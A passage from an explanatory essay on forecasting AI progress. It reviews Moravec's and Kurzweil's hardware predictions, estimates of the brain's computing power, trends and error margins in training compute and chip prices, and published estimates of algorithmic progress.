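The hardware forecasts from the late 1970s onwards have been fairly accurate, but by the time a supercomputer reached the target, Moravec had raised it. Although the target rose tenfold between the two books, his date for a personal computer to reach it stayed near 2030, because computing prices fell faster in the 1990s than he had expected.

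An H100 costs $30,000 and provides 10^15 FLOP per second, so 10^14 FLOP per second costs about $3,000. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, that is three times the price Moravec forecast in 1998 for 100 million MIPS. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, used an empirical formula to convert 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, which $1,000 already covers at the H100's price. These prices are fractions of the price of a whole H100, and home computer buyers can't buy part of one. Still, a factor of three is a small gap for a forecast made nearly three decades ago, and the forecast period runs until the end of 2029.

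Grace also questioned why AI should have to wait for a $1,000 machine. A computer that did the work of someone earning about $50 an hour, and lasted three years, would be worth about $1 million. Developers should therefore be willing to pay a thousand times Moravec's price, which would bring the date forward by more than a decade. Grace calculated that the computing power Moravec thought would match the brain cost about $3 an hour in 2015. She concluded that if his estimate was right and hardware mattered far more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun.

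### Whether ability followed the hardware

Moravec argued that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. His evidence came largely from computer vision. With 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, with 10 MIPS it could track complicated grey patches, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Similarly, good programs for reading printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared after 100 MIPS.

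AI progressed slowly between 1960 and 1990, even though computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful. Moravec (1998) argues in *Power and Presence* that AI researchers got almost none of the increase. They could afford $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. Computing became cheaper about as fast as their budgets shrank, so their programs stayed near 1 MIPS for thirty years. After 1990 the power available to a typical AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and during those years robots began to drive across country and personal computers began to recognise speech. Chess programs had improved throughout the earlier decades because computer companies lent their best machines to run them, for the publicity.

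In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected that these examples came from the areas most favourable to Moravec's argument. He said that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought progress there depended on computing power. They worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was their programs' lack of knowledge.

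Hanson also asked whether funders should dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. The researchers have enough computing power in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten of them and spends the savings on hardware, those ten have enough in year 14. The gain is only six years because spending a hundred times more on each machine has the same effect as six or seven annual halvings of the price. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He still regarded computing power as "the pacing factor for AI" under normal conditions.

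One of Moravec's later forecasts is easier to grade because it specified both the computing power and the ability. In 2000 he wrote that the first "universal robots", which could be programmed for almost any simple chore, might exist by 2010 and would need 5,000 MIPS. By his own 2009 figure, which Grace quotes, a home computer had about 10,000 MIPS. That was twice the power he had thought necessary, but universal robots were not available by 2010. Robot vacuum cleaners, which he had expected as an early consumer product, did go on sale.

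### Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between its neurons. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2019. In 2025, six years after that date, it took twenty H100s, which cost about $600,000, several hundred times the price he predicted.

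In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil halved his estimate of the computing needed to match the human brain, to 10^16 calculations per second. Ten H100s provide that much and cost $300,000, or about $11 an hour over three years of continuous use, before electricity and other equipment. That is less than most professionals earn per hour, but the purchase price is far beyond a household's computer budget. Kurzweil's price forecast failed, though a business can now afford the amount of computing he thought necessary.

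Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029. In 2002 he bet $20,000 against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by then. Under the rules, three judges each question the computer and three people for two hours apiece. Jones and Bergen's games had a median length of eight messages, so their result is encouraging for Kurzweil but would not win him the bet.

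At the end of 2011, Legg published a forecast on his blog that described the arrival of human-level AGI with a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. The most likely year was 2025 and the mean was 2028. If the curve starts in 2012, its median falls near the end of 2026, so about half of the probability still lies ahead. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Kurzweil's argument about exponential growth in computing had influenced him. Legg's distribution doesn't include a hardware price, so there is no separate hardware claim to evaluate.

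Legg also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato model met much of that description in 2022, a little over two years late. It could chat, describe images and control a robot arm.

It is too early to call either man's main date a failure. By October 2026 AI systems could converse convincingly, write software and prove new theorems, but people still disagreed about whether any of them was human-level. Moravec's forecast for ability is also still open. In 1998 he expected machines to overtake people within about fifty years at the skills he thought hardest to automate, including locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. Machines can now hold a conversation but have not yet matched people at general physical work.

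### How uncertain the brain estimates are

In the peer commentary on Moravec's paper, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a poor guide to the rest of the brain because it is a flat, highly specialised tissue, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He made his own rough estimate by grouping the neurons of the cortex into about 10^8 columns with 10^14 links between them. If each link carries 100 signals per second and each signal takes one instruction, the total is 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that evolution should favour the most effective computing for a given volume of tissue, but he accepted that the retina was atypical and that his number could be too high or too low.

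Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares several methods of estimating this figure. One starts with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, this comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%.

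Some estimates are much higher because they are for emulating a brain, which means copying its workings in detail. Grace reports that Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that this would take 10^18 FLOP per second if the brain is simulated as a network of neurons that exchange signals, 10^22 if the simulation includes the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10^25 if it also includes their chemistry. A machine may not need any of that detail to perform as well as a brain, just as a calculator can do arithmetic without copying neurons.

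| Estimate | FLOP per second | Cost in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $3,000 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | $30,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $300,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, signals only | 10^18 | $30 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behaviour | 10^22 | $300 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry | 10^25 | $300 trillion |

With Moravec's instructions and Kurzweil's calculations counted as FLOP, the estimates in the table span eleven orders of magnitude. Grace estimated in 2015 that computing became ten times cheaper about every four years. At that rate, the highest figure becomes affordable 44 years after the lowest. A forecaster can narrow the range by deciding whether the goal is to match the brain's performance or to copy the brain. Carlsmith's range for matching performance still covers four orders of magnitude, or 16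 years at the same rate.

### Running a mind and training one

All these figures describe the computing needed to run a mind, and creating one takes far more. Moravec recognized this difference in 1998. He expected manufacturers to train robot software on machines perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside each robot, then copy the finished program into every robot they sold. But he based his dates on the price of the robot's own computer.

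Llama-3.1-405B shows how much more computation it can take to train a model than to run it. A model of this type performs roughly two FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. At ten tokens a second, faster than anyone types, it needs about 8 × 10^12 FLOP per second. That is less than a tenth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, yet the model passed Turing's test. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, enough to run the finished model at that speed for about 150,000 years.

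Moravec's estimate was more than enough for running a machine that can pass for a person in a short text conversation, though not necessarily one that can do everything a person does. But his target didn't include training. A single H100 has the 10^15 FLOP per second that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain, but it would need more than 15,000 years to train Grok 4. Brain-equivalent hardware can therefore become affordable long before anyone can afford to train a mind to run on it.

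Forecasters can also try to derive the training requirement from biology. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second uses about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times that. Either today's training methods are much less efficient than human learning, or a lifetime is the wrong comparison because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Cotra's Biological Anchors model uses both a human lifetime and evolution as anchors for training compute. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this approach.

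### Finding the program

Even unlimited computing power is useless without a program to run. Moravec recalls that John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford, believed the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for human-level AI. McCarthy joked that the field was waiting for two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right about the computers, a forecast of when hardware will match the brain is little help in predicting when AI will arrive.

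Moravec replied that faster hardware makes the program easier to find. In 1976 he compared the problem to flight. Early inventors with weak engines had to get the aerodynamics almost exactly right, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers could then refine crude aeroplanes that already flew. Researchers with slow computers likewise have to look for extremely efficient methods, which may not exist, while those with fast computers can try wasteful methods, compare rival ideas by experiment and improve whichever works. In 2000 Moravec added that natural intelligence had evolved in small steps, so engineers could also reach it gradually, without great theories.

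Language models fit this argument fairly well. Their developers used a general learning method, a lot of text and enough computing power to extract the kind of knowledge that ICOT's programmers had to write by hand. This partly answers Hanson, because developers were then short of computing power and data instead of knowledge.

But the argument doesn't produce a date. Hanson pointed out that Moravec's model left out how many trials the search would take, what each would cost and how the number of trials would rise with the number of researchers. Without those figures, a forecaster can't tell whether the program will appear as soon as the hardware is affordable or decades later. Grace calculated that running a computer at Moravec's estimate for the brain had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker by about 2009, some 16 years before Jones and Bergen published their Turing test result.

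## Extrapolating the supply of computing power, with its margin of error

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a fixed amount of computing would become cheap. Since about 2012, AI developers have bought more chips each year and run them for longer instead of waiting for prices to fall, so the computing used in the largest training runs has grown much faster than chip performance. A forecast of training compute therefore has to extend several trends at once, each with its own margin of error and limit.

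### Three factors in a training run

The size of a training run is

training compute = spending on chips × FLOP per second per dollar × length of the run × share of peak speed achieved.

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 H100 chips for $3 billion and trains a model on them for 100 days, and that the chips average a third of their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. The run uses about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, a little over half of what Grok 4's training used.

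The share of peak speed can't rise above one, so long-run growth has to come from the other three factors. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, which already includes the cost of using chips for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 gives growth of about 2.5-fold a year in the money invested in chips.

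| Factor | Growth per year | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips for the run | about 2.5x | Budgets, chip factories, electricity |
| FLOP per second per dollar | 1.49x | Slower progress in chip design and manufacture |
| Length of the run | 1.4x | A practical maximum of about a year |

Training runs will probably stop getting longer before the other sources of compute growth slow. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to last a full year by around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036, and thinks longer ones are unlikely under current conditions. Instead of starting a two-year run now, a developer could wait a year and start a one-year run with the same chip budget, finishing on the same day. If chips and training methods together improve more than twofold during the year of waiting, the shorter run produces the better model. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training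 compute falls from 5.2-fold to 3.7-fold a year unless spending on chips grows faster.

### Hindcasting a price trend

Of the three factors, the price of computation has the longest record, so it is the easiest to test. A forecaster can estimate the error of a method by hindcasting, which means applying it to past data and comparing its output with what followed. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. Their procedure was:

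1. Choose a technology and a past year, and ignore all later prices.
2. Calculate the average yearly change in the logarithm of the price over the previous few years (five in the main test).
3. Continue that change from the latest price for up to 20 years.
4. Compare the forecasts with the real prices, then move to another year and repeat.

This gave them 6,391 forecasts to score.

In this model, the logarithm of the price follows a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock whose typical size is K. Shocks are permanent. If a new factory makes chips unusually cheap one year, the next year's price starts from the lower level instead of returning to the old trend line. The forecast should therefore start from the latest price, even if it is off the trend line.

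The error at a horizon of τ years has two sources. The shocks still to come add K² to the expected squared error every year, or τK² in total. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m yearly changes, so the estimate has a squared error of K²/m, and extending it for τ years multiplies this by τ². Adding the two gives

expected squared error ≈ K² × (τ + τ²/m).

With ten years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, the term in brackets is 10 + 100/10 = 20. The typical error is K times the square root of 20, or about 4.5K.

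The paper's full formula gives a larger figure. K is itself an estimate, and allowing for this multiplies the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which raises the typical error to 5.1K. The shocks are also autocorrelated, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond represent this with a parameter θ, the share of one year's shock that carries over to the next, and replace the bracket with

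[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

At the preferred value of 0.63, the typical error is about 6.7K, 50% larger than in the simple version. The correction is an approximation that works best with more than 30 years of data, but ignoring autocorrelation is worse. Without the correction, the model predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones.

The value of 0.63 is less certain than the rest of the formula, because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the errors they observed. When they averaged direct estimates from the individual technologies, they got only 0.25, too low to explain those errors. They suspect that the true value differs between technologies, but most of their price series are too short to show it.

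For transistors, the logarithm of the price fell by 0.50 a year and K was 0.24. A ten-year forecast from ten years of data would predict a fall of about 150-fold, with a typical error of a factor of five in either direction. That error is 1.6 on the logarithmic scale, equivalent to a little over three years of falling prices. For memory chips, the logarithm of the price fell at a similar rate, 0.45 a year, but K was 0.38, so the typical error would be a factor of 13, or nearly six years. Moravec's 1998 price forecast was off by a factor of roughly three, which is small by this standard.

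These errors apply to technologies that people already know to be improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the middle of the period couldn't have known which ones to drop. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress also appears to have been slightly slower than the method predicted, though few of the price series are long enough to test this.

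AI chips have a much shorter record than transistors. Epoch AI's trend in performance per dollar starts in 2023, which gives about three yearly changes. Measuring prices every month would hardly help, because in this method the estimated drift depends only on the first and last prices. Three changes are also too few to estimate K usefully, but K can be estimated from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, and their fitted line implies a K of about 0.32 for something that improves by 49% a year. Performance per dollar would then rise about fivefold between 2026 and 2030, with a typical error of a factor of 2.7, or 3.4 with autocorrelation. The larger error gives a range from 1.5-fold to 17-fold. Longer series for ordinary computer chips would narrow that range if AI chips follow the same trend.

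### Whether prices follow time or production

The generalised form of Moore's law makes price depend only on the date. Under a rival rule, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well six such rules would have predicted past costs for 62 technologies. The other four rules used current yearly production, production with a one-year delay, or combinations of these variables.

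Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. Goddard's law, which uses only yearly production, did worse at short horizons. A combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so searching for a better formula gains little. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) also found Wright's law only slightly better than Moore's. The two usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, so their agreement is weak evidence that a forecast is accurate.

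They are similar because when production grows exponentially, total experience does too, so a price that falls with experience also falls steadily with time. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential growth in production for almost every technology in their data.

Moore's law and Wright's law would predict different prices if production stopped growing. Suppose that cumulative production has been doubling every year, so this year's output is half of everything ever made. If output then stays level, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes four, and the next eight. The price keeps falling at the old rate under Moore's law, but soon falls very slowly under Wright's law. AI chip production is still growing fast, so we can't tell from recent prices which law applies to AI chips. If Wright's law applies, a pause in spending would also slow the improvement in FLOP per dollar.

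### Forecasts of training compute compared with the record

Trends in training compute cover fewer years than trends in chip prices, and the published estimates disagree. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. A later addendum found that it had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. OpenAI attributed the faster growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, and less to better chips.

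OpenAI's data covered 15 systems and ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from October 2017. Alex Lyzhov added seven later models in 2021 and found that growth had almost stopped. The largest model of 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have produced about a 500-fold increase.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) explained both results with a larger dataset of 123 systems. They argue that around the end of 2015, a few rich companies began to train models with about a hundred times the compute of ordinary ones. OpenAI had drawn a single line from ordinary models to these larger ones, which made growth look too fast. Lyzhov's comparison started from one of the large models, which made growth look too slow. Sevilla and colleagues measured the two groups separately.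 However, they first sorted the models by intuition and only afterwards justified the division with a statistical rule, and they say they are not confident in it.

| Source | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Notable systems, 1959–2012 | about 2 years | 1.4x |
| OpenAI | Largest runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5x |
| Lyzhov | Largest runs, 2018–2020 | over 2 years | under 1.4x |
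| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3x |
| Epoch AI | Leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5x |

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, provides a test of these rates. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, according to OpenAI's figures. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run would have reached about 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the extrapolation is about 50,000 times too high. At fivefold annual growth, compute would take almost seven years to increase by that factor.

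The 2022 trend for large models errs in the other direction. It was at about 8 × 10^23 FLOP at the start of 2022, and doubling every 9.9 months would have brought it to 1.5 × 10^25 by July 2025, about 33 times too low. This is partly because Grok 4 set a record, while the trend runs through the middle of the large models. But Sevilla and colleagues had data on only 16 large models and warned that the apparently slower growth might be noise. If they had applied their growth rate for ordinary models to the large ones, the forecast would have been only about four times too low.

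Farmer and Lafond's formula would have given some warning of how far a forecast from OpenAI's trend could miss. Their link between speed and volatility comes from technologies that improved far more slowly than training compute grew, so it may not hold here. If it does, growth of 11.5-fold a year implies a K of about 1.9. With five years of data and a forecast nearly eight years ahead, even the simple formula gives a typical error of several thousand-fold, so an error of 50,000-fold is not very surprising. A forecaster who gave only the date would have hidden how uncertain it was.

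Less than two months after OpenAI's analysis appeared, Carey (2018) argued in a piece for AI Impacts that experiments growing at the rate it reported would quickly become unaffordable. OpenAI also expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought it could continue for several more years. It estimated that the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. With 11.5-fold annual growth and chips improving by 49% a year, a single run would have needed the entire trillion in about six years.

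The best-known warning came later, in Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), a report for the Georgetown research centre CSET. The report extended the 3.4-month doubling time and concluded that cost, a limited supply of chips and engineering difficulties would soon slow the growth of training compute, and that the slowdown might already have begun. Growth did fall below OpenAI's rate, and CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later described slower growth in the early 2020s. But growth was still very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the top language models has increased about 10,000-fold since 2020, so it would have been a serious mistake to take the warning to mean that training compute would level off.

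### Why a spending trend can break

Reductions in the cost of making chips usually last, because engineers build each new design on what they have already learned. Thousands of people at competing companies contribute to these reductions, so the failure of one project rarely stops the trend. But spending on training depends on a few boards of directors, who set the budget each year and can cut it in a single meeting.

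The size of the economy also limits spending, whereas a price can keep falling by a third every year without anyone running out of money. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total capital spending on AI chips and data centres at a rate approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is almost 1% of world output and about 3% of America's. It already takes most of the operating profits of the giant cloud companies leading the construction. If spending doubled every year, it would exceed today's world output after seven years.

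The price a developer pays can also temporarily move against the long-run trend. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. Epoch AI reports that hourly rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026 because demand exceeded supply, even though each new generation of chips offered more computation per dollar.

Forecasting when growth will level off is harder than measuring how fast it is now. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of the Oxford group's work on cost trends, and the group has since turned to forecasting when growth levels off. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) uses 120 mature technologies to build a method for forecasting S-curves, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens. It mentions AI as a possible use. Its 90% interval for the world's solar electricity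 generation in 2050 runs from 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours, a factor of 16. Solar power has decades of data, so an S-curve for AI spending would presumably be at least as uncertain.

### How much room is left

In recent years the leading developers have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, a 17-fold increase. Its electricity capacity rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. In 2025 OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled while the world's total roughly tripled.

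Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they continued to quadruple their capacity every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry produces chips. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require total capital spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

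A single training run has more room to grow. The world had the equivalent of roughly 16 million working H100s at the end of 2025. At a third of peak speed, they could perform about 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, and training Grok 4 took 0.3% as much. But the largest runs have been growing fivefold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If both rates continue, the largest run's share of the world's AI compute will double every year.

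The result for 2030 depends on which of the three factors stop growing. The table starts from Grok 4 in mid-2025 and assumes 5.2-fold annual growth for at least the first three years.

| What happens from mid-2028 | Largest run in mid-2030 |
|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 1.9 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Growth falls to 2.5x a year | 4.4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Only performance per dollar improves | 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP |

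The middle case corresponds to training runs of constant length and spending that rises 70% a year, the recent rate at the large cloud companies. The first case is hard to believe. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, one developer would have to use the equivalent of nearly a fifth of it on a single run for a whole year, when most chips are busy serving customers or running experiments. After two years of different growth, the first and last cases differ by a factor of 12, much more than the typical error in chip prices over four years. Forecasters should therefore work more on the spending assumption than on the price trend.

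Other studies also expected considerable growth. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined limits on electricity, chip manufacturing, data and communication between chips, and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach that size in early 2029, so this estimate suggests the present rate could last until about then. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) thought that companies the size of today's largest technology firms could pay for very large increases in computing power without any breakthrough in chip manufacturing. Growth beyond that would require more money than such firms have or a fundamentally new kind of computing.

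### Testing the trend when developers stop publishing

A developer with more chips doesn't have to use them for a larger training run, so a correct forecast of its chips can still lead to a wrong forecast of its next training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI had found that extra training on reasoning problems improved a model more per FLOP than making the model larger, and under time pressure it applied this to a smaller model. Its total computing capacity was quadrupling in 2025, but about half of that capacity served customers. Epoch AI also notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments instead of final training runs.

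Forecasts of individual runs have also become difficult to check. Developers of the closed frontier models of 2026 don't release the details needed to estimate their training compute, and there appears to be no public estimate. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed models after early 2025, and in mid-2026 it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. The estimate of fivefold growth since 2020 is therefore based mostly on older models. If growth had slowed sharply in 2026, or sped up, the published trend might not show it for years.

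Outsiders can still check whether enough hardware exists to continue the fivefold trend. If the trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run by November 2026 would have taken about 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre at that time, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Running for 100 days at a third of its peak speed, it could perform almost exactly that many operations. A developer could therefore have kept up with the trend at a single site, though nobody outside the companies can confirm that any developer did.

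Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The fivefold trend would then require a run of about 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP, which would take Hyperion nearly nine months. To stay on the trend, a developer would have to accept a run of that length, spread the work over several sites or find a much larger data centre.

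## Adjusting for better algorithms

Effective compute grows with algorithmic progress as well as physical compute. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year, partly because researchers measure different things under the same name.

### From a ratio to a multiplier

The basic measurement has four steps:

1. Choose a test and a score.
2. Find how much training compute the first model to reach that score used.
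3. Find the smallest amount of training compute that reached it in a later year.
4. Divide the first amount by the second. For a yearly rate, take the root that matches the number of years between them.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used as their baseline AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. They measured the compute each later network needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on the same photographs. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and each pass took half as many FLOP. Over seven years, a 44-fold improvement averages about 1.7-fold a year.

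Small choices affect this figure. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast a network learns, which often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold.

Hernandez and Brown combined the 25-fold improvement in algorithms between 2012 and 2018 with OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two, they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold, meaning that a developer using 2012 methods would have needed 7.5 million times the compute of 2012's largest run to match the largest systems of 2018. Nobody has tried this, and Hernandez and Brown call the estimate more speculative than the rest of their work. The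 25-fold gain comes from image recognition, while many of the largest systems played games or processed language.

They suspected that the 25-fold estimate was too low. In machine translation, the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell 61-fold in three years. The method also misses the advances that first made a task possible, because measurement can begin only once some system has reached the chosen score.

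### Estimates for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Leaving out a constant that they usually dropped, it is

loss = A / (N × e^(nt))^α + B / (D × e^(dt))^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and t is the number of years since a base year. The other letters are constants to estimate from the data. Better methods make the model and its training text behave as if they were larger, and these effective sizes grow at yearly rates n and d. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply. If effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data doubled every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

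The estimated doubling time was 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold gain per year (1.8 to 6.3). After an update to the data, Epoch AI gives a much wider interval for the yearly gain, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 implies a gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

A year later a different team tried to cover a wider range of abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single ability score. They then assumed that

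ability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family used one training method. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

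The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. The yearly gain is fourfold with the k from Llama 2 and twentyfold with the k from Llama 3.1. When k is low, extra compute explains little of the improvement in ability, and the formula attributes the rest to algorithms. The full range is from no gain to 50-fold a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, used a more direct method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a dozen scores on a general index of AI ability, it fits a line through the models that each set a new record for the least compute used to reach that score. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold a year by a subjectively weighted average.

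The individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and each contains only a few models. Epoch AI points to GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be more than 200 million-fold. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama-3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for the high rate. Removing both left the median at 16-fold and lowered the average to 44-fold. The commenter withdrew the objection and expected the compute needed to reach one score to fall about 13-fold over the next year.

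| Study | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many tests, most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 30,000x |

### Why the estimates differ

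Catch-up progress is how quickly the cost of matching an existing model falls. Frontier progress is how quickly better algorithms raise the highest ability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. Catching up is easier because followers know the goal is achievable and may know how the leader reached it. MIRI measured catch-up progress, which matters for predicting how soon smaller companies or criminals could train a dangerous model. To predict when a new ability will first appear, a forecaster needs the frontier rate, so using the catch-up rate of 60-fold a year in the waiting-time formula would make the date far too early.

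*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also found the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier. At the frontier, compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry added a factor of only 7.5. Techniques specific to one developer could change the compute needed for a given ability by up to 61-fold. This casts doubt on the 2024 estimate, because Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

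Distillation further reduces the compute needed to catch up. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, and researchers usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute. But training the teacher also took compute, and distilling existing models doesn't by itself advance the frontier. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models for this reason, but developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation. MIRI included them, which makes sense for a study of catch-up progress.

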